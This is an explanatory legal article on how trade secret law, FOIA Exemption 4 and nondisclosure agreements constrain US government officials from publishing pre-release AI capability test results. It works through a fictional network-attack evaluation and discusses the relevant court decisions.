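# Trade secret and confidentiality law as a limit on publishing government AI test results

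## What do government testers learn about an unreleased AI model?

Trade secret and confidentiality law limits what U.S. officials may tell the public about the AI models they test. A government unit now examines many of the most capable models before developers offer them to customers, and it can discover abilities that a developer has not announced, such as breaking into a computer network or giving real help to someone building a chemical weapon. Several rules affect whether officials may publish such findings. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets without legal authority. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives anyone the right to request government records, exempts business secrets. The agreements under which developers lend their models also include secrecy terms. Classification rules and White House instructions are a separate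 reason officials stay silent, and have been a major one since June 2026.

### Who tests, and with whose permission

Pre-release testing is government evaluation of a model before its developer offers it to the public. In the United States, a small unit of the Commerce Department, here called the Center, does most of this work. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

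The Center tests models under agreements with developers. In May 2026 its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. OpenAI and Anthropic had been partners since 2024, so by Tom's Hardware's count every major American developer now took part. The testers focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Evaluators from other agencies may join them, and some testing can take place in classified facilities.

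Britain's counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is bigger. The Associated Press put the Center's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, described the Center as "a bit player" in current debates.

Both bodies depend on the developer's consent. UK AISI tests under voluntary arrangements, and in the United States, congressional proposals for mandatory evaluation had not become law as of late November 2026, according to *United States*, a survey by the lawyer Tam. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also relies on consent. It directed several agencies to design a framework through which developers could give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing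 them with other trusted partners. That access comes with nondisclosure requirements, and the order disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

How freely developers can refuse in practice is less clear. In July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed whether the scheme was "truly voluntary" among the open questions. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not released it by September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described approval before release as in effect the administration's "current approach", though only in a parenthesis and without giving evidence. On paper, at least, a developer may refuse, so it can attach conditions to its help, and secrecy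 is an obvious one.

### Three layers of information

In a fictional case, a developer lends the Center an unreleased model with its safeguards removed. Testers place the model in a simulated company network and ask it to carry out a 20-step attack that ends with control of the whole system. The model completes all 20 steps in 4 of 10 runs. The developer plans to release the model in two weeks, and Center officials want to tell the public about the result now.

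Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. According to NIST's announcement, developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can examine security risks thoroughly. A refusal shows only that the safeguard worked on that occasion, and testers also want to know what the model could do for someone who got past it.

What the Center holds at the end of such a test falls into three layers.

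| Layer | Contents | In the fictional case |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied material | Access to the model, versions without safeguards, technical documents, release plans | The model without safeguards, its documentation, the release date |
| Test data | Prompts, transcripts, scores | The simulated network and the task, ten transcripts, the score of 4 out of 10 |
| Conclusions | Judgements about what the model can do and how dangerous that is | "This model can carry out a long network attack without human help" |

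The term "test result" covers the test data and the conclusions together, and leaves out the supplied material.

Material that developers supply to testers has the most straightforward claim to secrecy. In *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race*, written testimony to a House subcommittee, UCLA law and engineering professor Villasenor (2025) lists AI information that trade secret law can protect, including algorithms, source code, design documents, the selection of training data, knowledge from testing about how to improve performance, and plans for bringing a product to market. Some bills in Congress would require developers to supply more material. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would require them to hand over the model itself and information about training, safety tests and deployment plans, according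 to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

Test data comes partly from the testers and partly from the developer's model. The testers write the task and build the simulated network, but the transcripts record the model's output, sometimes including step-by-step reasoning that the developer hides from ordinary customers. The score also depends on both, because a model's success rate changes with the tools, instructions and number of attempts that testers allow it. Transcripts of a successful attack may also contain working attack methods, which is a reason for caution unrelated to commerce.

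Conclusions depend on knowledge from outside the test. Ten runs is a small sample, so a success rate of 4 in 10 is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to about 69%. To call the capability dangerous, officials also have to judge whether the simulation resembles real networks, whether human defenders would notice the intrusion, and what attackers can already do with existing tools. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency reaches a formal conclusion of this type by deciding, based on a classified benchmarking process, whether a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model".

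Officials can therefore publish a conclusion in one sentence without disclosing how the model works. The sentence may still disclose some information the company supplied. If officials announce that a named company's unreleased model can attack networks, they also reveal that the model exists, and adding that it will go on sale in two weeks reveals the launch plan.

### When a capability is a secret

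Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), section 1839 of the federal criminal code, almost any financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information, in any form, can be a trade secret if it meets certain conditions. *Trade Secret—Defined*, a jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lists three: the information is actually secret, its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it has independent economic value because it is secret.

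Secrecy in this sense means secrecy from people who could profit from the information. Until 2016, the test was whether "the public" knew it. Congress then replaced "the public" with any other person who could obtain economic value from disclosing or using the information. A fact that competing laboratories generally know is therefore not a trade secret, even if the public does not know it. This definition, in Section 1839, applies to that section's chapter on the theft of trade secrets. The term has a narrower meaning under FOIA, and the Trade Secrets Act has its own wording.

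Testers may find a capability that the developer never noticed, which raises the question of whether a company can hold a trade secret it doesn't know about. Villasenor thinks a company can own a trade secret it does not understand, because the definition requires that outsiders not know the information but doesn't mention what the owner knows. His example is an algorithm that a company's AI system has developed by itself and that no employee can explain. That differs considerably from a capability discovered by a government tester, because the company in his example at least knows that it has something that works. He also points out that holding a right differs from asserting it, since a company that sues has to describe its secret in some detail.

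Confidential commercial information covers business information that its owner keeps private, whether or not it qualifies as a trade secret. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), which Villasenor quotes, the Supreme Court held that commercial or financial information is confidential at least where it is "both customarily and actually treated as private by its owner" and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court's wording does not separately require that the information be valuable to a rival. An unannounced launch date easily meets the test. Villasenor urges the government to give such an assurance expressly whenever it needs AI trade secrets for regulatory purposes. Even then, he wants compelled disclosure kept to a minimum because hackers can break into government databases. He also warns against companies using trade secrets to avoid liability.

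Information about an unreleased capability has commercial value chiefly because a competitor could act on it. A rival that learns a model can complete a 20-step attack knows that this is possible, and can move researchers and computing power towards the same goal or launch its own model sooner. The score shows the rival what to aim for but not how to achieve it. With full transcripts, it could also study the model's tactics, or even train its own model on the transcripts.

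Damage to reputation is a different kind of loss. If customers stay away because the Center has called a model dangerous, the developer loses money even though no competitor has used its secret. A developer that objects to publication may well be worried about both losses, but only the loss from a competitor using its secret fits comfortably within the definition of a trade secret.

Releasing a model removes much of the secrecy about what it can do. Section 1839 does not count reverse engineering or independent derivation as improper means, so outsiders may lawfully work out a product's capabilities. On the day the fictional developer puts its model on sale, any security firm can buy access, test the model on a simulated network and publish a score. The public version's capabilities are then readily ascertainable, and the developer will probably have published some scores itself.

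Outsiders still cannot test the version without safeguards after the model's release. A security firm that repeats the Center's test on the public model may see it refuse at the first step and record no successes in ten runs. Only the developer and the government would know the Center's result of 4 out of 10, possibly for as long as the model is on the market. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, users with the right skills can close this gap by training the safeguards away. Developers of such "open" models usually still keep some secrets, as Villasenor observes, including the training data, source code and methods behind the weights. A user might also trick the public version into ignoring its safeguards, against the developer's terms of use. The text of section 1839 does not plainly settle whether that counts as a proper means of finding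 something out.

### May an official publish, and must an agency release?

Officials may publish a test result on their own initiative unless the Trade Secrets Act, the terms of the access agreement, classification, or orders from superiors prohibit it. Even when nothing prohibits publication, they may choose not to publish. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the Center had stopped publishing its research.

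Under FOIA, anyone may request a record that an agency already holds, and the agency must release it unless one of the statute's exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from a person, which includes companies. FOIA does not require an agency to write a report, hold a press conference or issue a warning.

The confusion usually starts with the word "exempt". A FOIA exemption permits an agency to refuse a request for information, but does not itself forbid the agency to publish that information. Any prohibition has to come from another source, such as the Trade Secrets Act or a contract. An official who calls a test result "exempt under FOIA" has therefore not explained why the agency could not publish it.

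The officials in the fictional case only have to decide whether they may publish the results, because nobody has requested them. If a journalist heard of the test and filed a FOIA request the same afternoon, the agency would ordinarily have 20 working days to decide whether to comply. The model's release is ten working days away, so the deadline would fall two weeks after the model went on sale.

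## What does the Trade Secrets Act forbid officials to disclose?

The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1905, makes it a crime for federal staff to disclose certain business information in a way "not authorized by law". It binds Center officials whether or not anyone has requested a test result. An official with legal authority to publish commits no offence, so much of the litigation has been about where that authority can come from.

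### The elements of the offence

The Act originally covered officers and employees of the United States and its agencies. The Commerce Department's *Trade Secrets Act, 18 USC 1905*, a copy of the statute with its amendments, lists the later additions, which were Justice Department antitrust agents in 1980, people acting for a federal housing regulator in 1992, and, in 2002, private-sector employees assigned to an agency under one chapter of federal personnel law. The 2002 addition covers anyone who "is or was" on such an assignment, so the duty continues after the person returns to the private employer. The wording for officials is only "being an officer or employee", which, read literally, excludes a tester who has left the Center. The Act also doesn't list contractors' staff or university researchers, although their contracts may separately require secrecy.

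The Trade Secrets Act applies only to information that an official gets through the job. It covers anything "coming to him in the course of his employment or official duties", and also what officials learn from an examination or investigation, or from a report filed with the agency. It therefore covers what a tester learns by running an examination as well as what she reads in a company's documents. Exemption 4 of FOIA is narrower on this point because it applies only to information "obtained from a person".

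The Act protects information that concerns or relates to a firm's "trade secrets, processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus", or to its identity, confidential statistical data, income, profits, losses or expenditures. The section does not define a trade secret. Information can be covered without being a trade secret itself, because it only has to relate to one of the listed subjects. The word "confidential" applies only to statistical data. Read literally, "identity" would stop an official from naming a company he had dealt with. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, has remarked on the Act's "oceanic" quality and observed that it appears to cover almost any commercial or financial data that a federal employee collects.

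The Act's list does not include "products", which matters for AI testing. An official who reports what a model can do is describing a product, and could argue that the report reveals nothing about the developer's processes or operations. The developer would reply that an unannounced capability is a trade secret, or at least relates to one.

The Act applies to any official who publishes, divulges or makes known the information "in any manner or to any extent", so it covers a remark to a reporter or the release of a single figure from a long report.

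The penalty for violating the Act is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. An offender also "shall be removed from office or employment", whatever sentence the judge chooses. Until 1996 the fine could not exceed $1,000, and since then the general federal rules on fines have applied. According to the Justice Department's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived page from its manual for prosecutors, the government has to prove, among other elements, that the defendant was a federal officer or employee and disclosed confidential information.

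Prosecutions appear to be rare. *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, from TRAC, a Syracuse University centre that compiles federal enforcement records, showed two prosecutions in fiscal year 2026 as of August. That count covers every kind of information the section protects, including tax returns, so the two cases may not have involved a company's secrets.

### Workforce statistics at Chrysler

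The Supreme Court settled most of the main points in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979; full opinion on Justia). Chrysler held government contracts, and an executive order barred contractors from discriminating in employment. Labor Department regulations made contractors report on their affirmative action programmes and the make-up of their workforces. The regulations also allowed the public to see these records, even those FOIA exempted, if an official found that release would serve the public interest without impeding the agency's work. The only exception was for records whose disclosure the law prohibited.

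In May 1975 the Defense Logistics Agency, which monitored Chrysler's employment practices, told the company that outsiders had asked for two documents about its assembly plant in Newark, Delaware. They were the plant's 1974 affirmative action plan and a report on a complaint investigation there, which Chrysler had never seen. Chrysler objected, but the agency decided to release both, and Chrysler sued on the day of the planned release.

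The trial judge found that Exemption 4 covered part of the material, the "manning tables", which list job titles and the number of people in each. He then ruled that a Labor Department regulation against violating § 1905 required the agency to withhold them. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that the Labor Department's disclosure regulations were law, so a release under them was "authorized by law". The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning and returned the case to the appeals court to decide whether § 1905 covered the documents.

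### Why the exemptions do not forbid anything

Chrysler's broadest claim was that FOIA itself barred the release. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the Court, rejected it. FOIA imposes a general duty to make records available, and its exemptions only limit that duty. The statute lets judges order an agency to hand over records but doesn't let them block a release. Committee reports from the 1960s also used permissive language, describing records that "may be" exempt.

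Congress could explicitly provide for a ban on disclosure when it wanted one. Rehnquist's example was a statute on research into preventing aircraft hijacking, which directed the head of the Federal Aviation Administration to issue the regulations he thought necessary to prohibit disclosure of research information that he believed would reveal trade secrets. The statute expressly covered information "obtained or developed" in the research, so Congress had considered secrets that might emerge from the government's own work.

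FOIA therefore protects a company's confidential information only as far as the agency chooses to withhold it. A developer that wants to stop the Center from publishing must rely on another law, as Chrysler did with § 1905.

The director of the Center cannot make a publication lawful under § 1905 just by approving it. The government's lawyers argued that the section applied only to employees who leak information without permission, and not to releases approved by the head of an agency. But Congress created the Act in 1948 by combining three older statutes, two of which applied to the people in charge. One expressly bound the members of the Tariff Commission as well as its staff, and another was addressed to the director of a statistical bureau in the Commerce Department. The earliest, from 1864, was aimed at tax agents who disclosed information about the businesses they inspected. Rehnquist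 also reasoned that if approval from the top were enough, any release an agency head endorsed would be "authorized by law", whatever the statutes provided.

However, the Court refused to let Chrysler sue under § 1905 itself, because courts rarely find a private right to sue in a criminal statute and nothing suggested that Congress had intended one here. A company can instead ask a court to review the agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general statute on how federal agencies act. A disclosure that violates § 1905 is "not in accordance with law" under the APA, and a court can set it aside, so the small number of prosecutions is a poor measure of the Act's practical force. *Reverse FOIA*, a chapter of the Justice Department's guide to FOIA, notes that companies occasionally bring such challenges against disclosures that nobody requested under that statute.

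### What counts as "authorized by law"

The Court accepted that a regulation can supply the authority if it has the force of law. To have that force, a regulation must affect people's rights and obligations rather than just organise the agency's own work. Congress must also have granted the agency power to make it, and the agency must have followed the procedure Congress prescribed. The Labor Department's disclosure rules plainly affected rights, both the public's right to see records and the contractors' right to keep them confidential. They failed the other two requirements, for reasons that also rule out most of the shortcuts Center officials might try.

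FOIA's disclosure requirement does not cover exempt material, so an agency cannot rely on FOIA as authority to release it.

The executive order on equal opportunity did not authorize the disclosure rules either. It told the Secretary of Labor to adopt whatever rules he thought "necessary and appropriate" to achieve its purposes. Because a president cannot create legislative power by order, the Court looked for an act of Congress behind it. The Court considered a 1949 statute on government procurement, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Equal Employment Opportunity Act of 1972, and found that Congress had not been concerned with public disclosure of trade secrets when it passed any of them. Finding authority in them would have meant holding that every statute that lets an agency collect information also lets the agency publish it. Rehnquist wrote that if the order had rested on a more clearly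 identifiable grant from Congress, the Court might have accepted disclosure rules that were merely compatible with its aims.

An order from President Trump to publish the Center's results would remove a political obstacle, but here too officials would need a statute authorizing the order before they could reveal anything that § 1905 protects.

The government also relied on 5 U.S.C. § 301, which lets the head of a department make rules about its staff, its business and the "custody, use, and preservation" of its records. This "housekeeping statute" descends from laws that helped George Washington's administration set up offices and file papers. Congress amended it in 1958 because agencies were citing it as a reason to withhold information. The sponsor, Representative Moss, assured the House that the amendment would not affect the confidential status of information under § 1905. The Court concluded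 that the power to manage records does not authorize an agency to publish a company's secrets. Regulations made under § 301 may still be valid for other purposes, but they do not lift the criminal prohibition in § 1905. The Commerce Department's internal rules on its own records would not lift it either, for the same reason.

The last issue was procedure. The Labor Department had published its rules as "interpretative" ones, without the formal notice and opportunity to comment that the APA requires for rules with the force of law. An interpretation or a general statement of policy cannot authorise disclosure under § 1905. If the Center announced that it would publish the results of every evaluation, that would be a statement of policy and would not authorise the disclosures.

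Justice Marshall, who agreed with the decision, explained that if any valid regulation were enough to authorize disclosure, the agencies that Congress meant to control could write their own exceptions to the Act. He also pointed out that an agency could repair the procedural defect. The lack of a grant of authority from Congress is harder to cure, though the grant need not be specific. A court need only be able to reasonably conclude that the grant "contemplates the regulations issued". Rehnquist cited a 1943 decision that allowed the Federal Communications Commission to regulate broadcasting networks under a statute that was not limited to technical engineering matters.

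### *CNA* and the reach of the Act

*Chrysler* left open how much information the Act covers, and the D.C. Circuit took up that question in *CNA Financial Corp. v. Donovan* (1987). Three affiliated insurance companies with government business had filed workforce reports much like Chrysler's. In April 1977 officials told them that a group called Women Employed had asked for the reports. The companies resisted disclosure for ten years, through several rounds of agency review. They warned that it would bring bad publicity and that rivals could work out their marketing strategy from the staffing figures.

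Lawyers for the Labor Department argued that the Act covered no more than the three older statutes combined. The agency would then be free to publish information that Exemption 4 covered but the Act did not. Judge Spottswood Robinson disagreed. After reviewing the history at length, he concluded that the Act reaches "at least" as far as the exemption. An agency must therefore withhold everything the exemption covers unless an effective regulation authorises disclosure.

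The companies still lost. Under the test then in use, their information was confidential only if disclosure was likely to cause substantial harm to their competitive position. The court accepted the Labor Department's finding that the figures were out of date and already partly public. It also held that Exemption 4 does not protect against harm from adverse publicity.

Because of that outcome, a judge elsewhere could treat Robinson's statement as an aside. The Justice Department's *CNA Financial Corporation, et al., Petitioners v. Ann McLaughlin, Secretary of Labor*, a brief of March 1988, opposed Supreme Court review partly because the documents fell outside Exemption 4. The facts therefore did not raise the question whether the Act protects everything inside the exemption.

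In *McDonnell Douglas Corporation v. Sheila E. Widnall* (1995, on Hall Approved), the D.C. Circuit stated that the government may not release a company's material once the company shows that it falls within Exemption 4. The court relied on *CNA* again in another McDonnell Douglas case (on FindLaw), about prices in an Air Force contract. The government has largely accepted this position in its advice to agencies. The Justice Department's *FOIA Update* had already warned in 1985 that business information differs from other exempt material because the Act independently prohibits its disclosure.

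Exemption 4 is now wider than it was in 1987. Since *Argus Leader* in 2019, a company no longer has to show likely competitive harm, and can rely on having kept the information private. If the Act covers at least what Exemption 4 covers, that decision also widened the criminal prohibition, although Congress had not amended § 1905. The insurers' staffing figures, to the extent that the companies had kept them private, would have a much better chance of protection today, as would scores that an AI developer has kept private.

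The scope of Exemption 4 affects what § 1905 prohibits, for a reason that the 1988 brief touches on in a footnote. When information falls outside Exemption 4 and no other exemption applies, FOIA requires an agency to release it on request. That legal duty makes the release "authorized by law", so § 1905 does not prohibit it. If Exemption 4 is read more broadly, FOIA requires and therefore authorizes fewer releases, and § 1905 can prohibit more of them.

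There is a decent case that later readings of FOIA do not automatically widen the Act. Congress passed the Act in 1948, almost two decades before FOIA, so it could not have meant the Act's scope to vary with how courts later read FOIA. Judges also tend to read doubtful criminal statutes narrowly, and in 1987 Robinson was comparing the Act with an exemption that required proof of harm. Officials who relied on these arguments would still take a considerable risk, because the broad words of § 1905 never included a harm requirement of their own.

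Robinson's phrase "at least" leaves open whether the Act covers anything beyond Exemption 4. The Justice Department's *FOIA Update* (1987) summarised his reasoning as making the Act and the exemption equal in scope. In *Chrysler*, the Supreme Court had called the possibility that the Act covers information outside the exemption theoretical, because the two texts are so similar, and noted that FOIA might then authorise disclosure.

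The Trade Secrets Act could cover more of the material that the government develops itself than Exemption 4 does, because the Act covers what officials learn through an examination, while Exemption 4 covers only what they obtain from a person. If the Act covered a test score but Exemption 4 did not, the Center could have authority to release the score in response to a journalist's FOIA request but might lack authority to publish it unprompted. The Supreme Court did not discuss agencies that publish information before anyone requests it.

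### The NIST statute as a source of authority

The Center's best existing candidate for authority to disclose is 15 U.S.C. § 272, which gives its parent agency, NIST, a general power to share its research results. If that power counts as authority under § 1905, the Center could publish even results that contain a developer's secrets.

The argument that section 272 authorizes NIST to publish test results starts from how it differs from the powers that failed in *Chrysler*. Section 272 is an act of Congress about what NIST does for the outside world, not a housekeeping rule. It makes sharing results one of the agency's functions, whereas the Labor Department had to infer a power to publish from a power to collect. Unlike the civil rights and procurement statutes in that case, a statute about sharing research is concerned with informing the public. Testing a model in a simulated network is research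 by any ordinary meaning of the word. And because the grant need not be specific, section 272 could authorize publication without mentioning AI or trade secrets.

On the other side, the Court in *Chrysler* asked whether Congress had been concerned with public disclosure of "trade secrets or confidential business information", which is narrower than a concern with publicity. An agency can share its own findings without a power to reveal other people's secrets, and most scientific agencies do. If a general power to publish were enough to authorize such disclosure, § 1905 would restrict little at any agency with a mission to inform the public.

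The Commerce Department's own history supports this reading. One of the three statutes that Congress merged into the Act governed the department's statistical bureau, which published figures about commerce. That statute still forbade the bureau's director to publish them in a way that revealed which firm had supplied the data. Congress saw no contradiction between a duty to publish and a duty to protect the companies that supplied the data, and the Center's lawyers would have to explain why § 272 should be read differently.

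The arguments against relying on § 272 are stronger where a result would reveal something the developer supplied, such as its documentation or launch plans. Where a result contains only the testers' own findings, the argument for relying on § 272 is stronger, but it matters more whether those findings are the company's secret at all. The Center would also have a stronger case under a regulation than under the statute alone. *CNA* recognised that agencies can adopt substantive rules on public access to their files. The Commerce Department could propose a rule that allowed the Center to publish dangerous capabilities, take comments from developers and the public, and cite § 272 as its authority. A court might still find that Congress had granted no such power, but it would be reviewing a balance between secrecy and safety that the Department had considered in advance.

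### The 20-step attack

In the fictional case, the officials are federal employees who learned what they know about the model through their work. Whether the remaining elements are met depends on what they publish and whether anything authorises it.

| What officials might publish | What it reveals about the developer | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| The release date, or extracts from the documentation | Plans and technical information that the developer supplied | Forbidden without separate authority |
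| The ten transcripts | The model's tactics, and perhaps its hidden reasoning | Probably forbidden |
| The developer's name and the score of 4 out of 10 | That the model exists, and what it can do | Disputed, with a serious risk of violation before release |
| The score without a name | Possibly the developer's identity, if readers can guess it | Unclear |
| A general warning that AI systems can now carry out long network attacks | Little or nothing about any one firm | Probably allowed |

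Leaving out the developer's name offers limited protection. Only a few companies build models of this kind, and if one of them launches a product two weeks after the announcement, readers will connect the two. The Act covers disclosure "to any extent", so a developer could argue that making it easy to identify amounts to naming it. The general warning is the safest choice, but it does not tell the operators of hospitals or power stations which product to watch for.

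Waiting until the model is on sale would solve only part of the problem, because the score came from the version without safeguards, which outsiders still could not test.

The officials could also ask the developer for permission to publish. The Act has no express exception for consent, but a developer that agrees to publication gives up the secrecy it would need to support a complaint.

If the developer refuses, a new regulation would ordinarily come too late. The APA requires an agency to publish a proposed rule for comment, then publish the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. An agency may skip both steps for good cause, such as when delay would be contrary to the public interest, and a dangerous model ten working days from release could reasonably qualify. An emergency rule would still need authority from Congress, and § 272 is the only source the Center could plausibly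 cite.

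## Does a test result produced by the government count as the company's secret?

Exemption 4 covers commercial information only when the government has "obtained" it "from a person", a term that includes companies but not federal agencies. In the fictional case, the Center's testers built the network, ran the model ten times and counted four successes. The developer never had that number, so it would have to explain how the government obtained the number from it. No court appears to have decided that question for an AI model. The nearest decisions concern hearing aids, plywood, emergency bank loans, workplace injuries, raisins and an airliner, and they do not all support the same answer.

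A developer is unlikely to avoid the "obtained from a person" requirement by claiming that the tested capability is a trade secret. The requirement does apply only to commercial and financial information other than trade secrets. But for FOIA purposes the D.C. Circuit limits trade secrets to things like a secret plan, formula, process or device used in making a product. According to the Department of Justice's guide to Exemption 4, the same court held in 2001 that an airbag's features and performance are not trade secrets, because they describe the end product, not how it is made. A model's success at attacking networks is also a fact about how a product performs.

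### Hearing aids

From 1955, the Veterans Administration (VA) required manufacturers who wanted to sell it hearing aids to send in samples. For the 1968 contracts, it paid the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, nearly $60,000 to test them. The VA then used a formula to combine the raw scores for distortion and other characteristics into a single quality score for each model. Each manufacturer received the raw scores for its own models, and nobody outside the government saw the rest. Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, asked for the raw scores, the quality scores and the formula, and sued when the VA refused.

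In *Consumers Union of US, Inc. v. Veterans Admin* (1969), Judge Croake held that Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act did not cover the VA's hearing aid test records. The VA had obtained only the hearing aids from outside, and government staff had produced the data with government equipment. He wrote that the VA would undoubtedly have had to disclose the results if it had bought the samples instead of accepting them free, and he did not think the source of the samples should make a difference.

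Croake nevertheless ordered the VA to release only the raw scores. He let it withhold the quality scores and the formula because he thought releasing them would do more harm than good, not because they belonged to the companies. Buyers might assume that the top-rated model was the best one for them, although people lose their hearing in different ways, and manufacturers who knew the formula might design hearing aids to suit it. Consumers Union appealed, but the appeals court dismissed the case as moot in 1971.

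The Center's testing is similar in outline, since a company lends a product and a government laboratory produces a test result. But other people could also obtain the products the VA tested, whereas nobody can buy an unreleased model without safeguards. Croake's second reason for his ruling was that the information was not confidential, because the VA had warned bidders for the 1968 contracts that it might lose control of the data. That reason would be harder to apply to the Center, whose agreements include nondisclosure terms. The ruling also came from a trial court, so it does not bind other courts.

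### Plywood

The usual wording of the rule on government-made data comes from Judge Spottswood Robinson's 1980 opinion in *Board of Trade v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, seven years before he wrote *CNA*. The Commission, which regulates futures markets, was reviewing the Chicago Board of Trade's plywood futures contract. Officials asked people who used the contract what was wrong with it, and promised at least some of them anonymity. When the Board demanded to know who had complained, the Commission released the comments with the names removed. The trial judge ordered it to release the names too. The D.C. Circuit sent the Exemption 4 question back to him because he had considered the names and the comments separately, when the sensitive fact was who had said what.

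Robinson observed that courts had limited the exemption to data "which have not been generated within the Government". The observation did not decide the case, because nobody disputed that the comments had come from outside the government, but later courts have relied on it.

He did decide that the information need not concern the person who supplied it, which affects how the Center should organise its testing. If the Center hires a private laboratory to run the 20-step attack, the laboratory is a person, and its report on the developer's model could be information obtained from a person. The Justice Department's guide cites a 2001 ruling from Colorado that outsiders' work can qualify even when an agency directs it. The guide also lists foreign government agencies among the "persons", so a score supplied by UK AISI could qualify for protection, while an identical score from the Center's own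 staff would not. A score from another federal agency would not qualify either. As Croake pointed out, agencies could otherwise make information secret by passing it to one another.

### Emergency loans

During the 2008 financial crisis, the news company Bloomberg asked the Federal Reserve Board which banks had borrowed from the regional Federal Reserve Banks in April and May 2008, how much, for how long and against what collateral. The Board refused under Exemption 4. In *Bloomberg, L.P. v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2010), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ruled for Bloomberg. Chief Judge Jacobs reasoned that a loan application contains information obtained from the borrower, but the loan itself is something the lender does. Readers who learned of a loan could infer that the bank had asked for it and accepted the terms, he wrote,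 but that did not mean the government had obtained the information from the bank.

The Board argued that the Reserve Banks granted these loans automatically, so the borrower's request in effect determined every detail. An AI developer could similarly argue that the model's ability determined the score and the testers merely recorded it. Jacobs rejected the Board's argument because officials reviewed each request and its collateral. He added that even an automatic loan would not exist until a Reserve Bank granted it. The same reasoning applies to a test score, which does not exist until someone runs the test.

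The comparison is limited because a loan is a government decision, while a score measures a company's product. The ruling fits more closely when an official puts a model into a legal category, as when the director of the National Security Agency decides that it is a "covered frontier model". That decision is the government's own, although classification may still keep it secret.

Jacobs also refused to let the Board withhold the records because publicity would make emergency lending less effective. He said the Board should ask Congress if it wanted an exemption for that. His reasoning makes it doubtful that a judge today would follow Croake and hold back records that no exemption covers. Officials at the Center also could not rely on Exemption 4 simply because publication might discourage developers from cooperating.

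### Injury rates, aircraft and raisins

A figure that an agency has calculated can still count as information from a company. OSHA Data, a business that resold government safety records, asked the Labor Department for injury data on tens of thousands of workplaces. The request included each site's injury rate, which the department calculated from numbers that the employers supplied. *New York Times Co. v. United States Department of Labor*, a later case, gives the formula:

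rate = (serious injuries and illnesses ÷ hours worked) × 200,000

The multiplier turns the result into a rate per 100 full-time workers. A factory with 12 serious injuries in 300,000 hours of work has a rate of 8. In *OSHA Data/CIH, Inc. v. United States Department of Labor*, OSHA Data argued that the rate was the government's own figure. Judge Rendell (2000) disagreed in a footnote for the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court. The judge reasoned that the rate was merely a ratio of numbers that had all come from employers, so it too was "obtained from a person".

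The footnote was a small part of the case, which was about who should pay an estimated $1.7 million to consult the companies, and the court took no position on whether the data were confidential. The footnote also covers only a rate that anyone could calculate from the employer's two numbers, whereas a test result such as 4 out of 10 can't be calculated from the developer's documents.

The ruling would matter if officials combined their own result with the developer's. Suppose the developer told the Center in confidence that its engineers had measured a success rate of 20%. If the Center publishes its own 40% result and says this is double the company's estimate, readers can work out the confidential figure. In *Gulf & Western* (1979), the D.C. Circuit allowed an agency to withhold parts of a government report for a similar reason, because readers could have used its figures to work out a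 contractor's information.

A more recent case from the same court concerns safety officials' own written comments. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft and later approved a modified version. Flyers Rights, a passengers' group, asked for the documents behind that approval (Tatel, 2023). The group argued that the FAA's own comments could not have come from Boeing. According to the Department of Justice's *Flyers Rts. Educ. Fund, Inc. v. FAA* (2021), the trial judge allowed the FAA to withhold the comments because outsiders might be able to extrapolate Boeing's information from them. The D.C. Circuit affirmed but noted, according to Justia's *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. v. FAA* (2023), that an agency will often be able to release some of its comments in this situation.

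The decision least helpful to the Center is probably *Lion Raisins v. USDA* (2004). Agriculture Department inspectors visited packing plants and recorded the weight, colour, size, sugar content and moisture of the raisins. According to the Justice Department's guide, the Ninth Circuit treated even the inspectors' own observations as information obtained from a person. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all have their headquarters in that court's territory. A judge who read the case literally might treat the government's measurements of a company's AI model in much the same way.

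### Whose information is the score?

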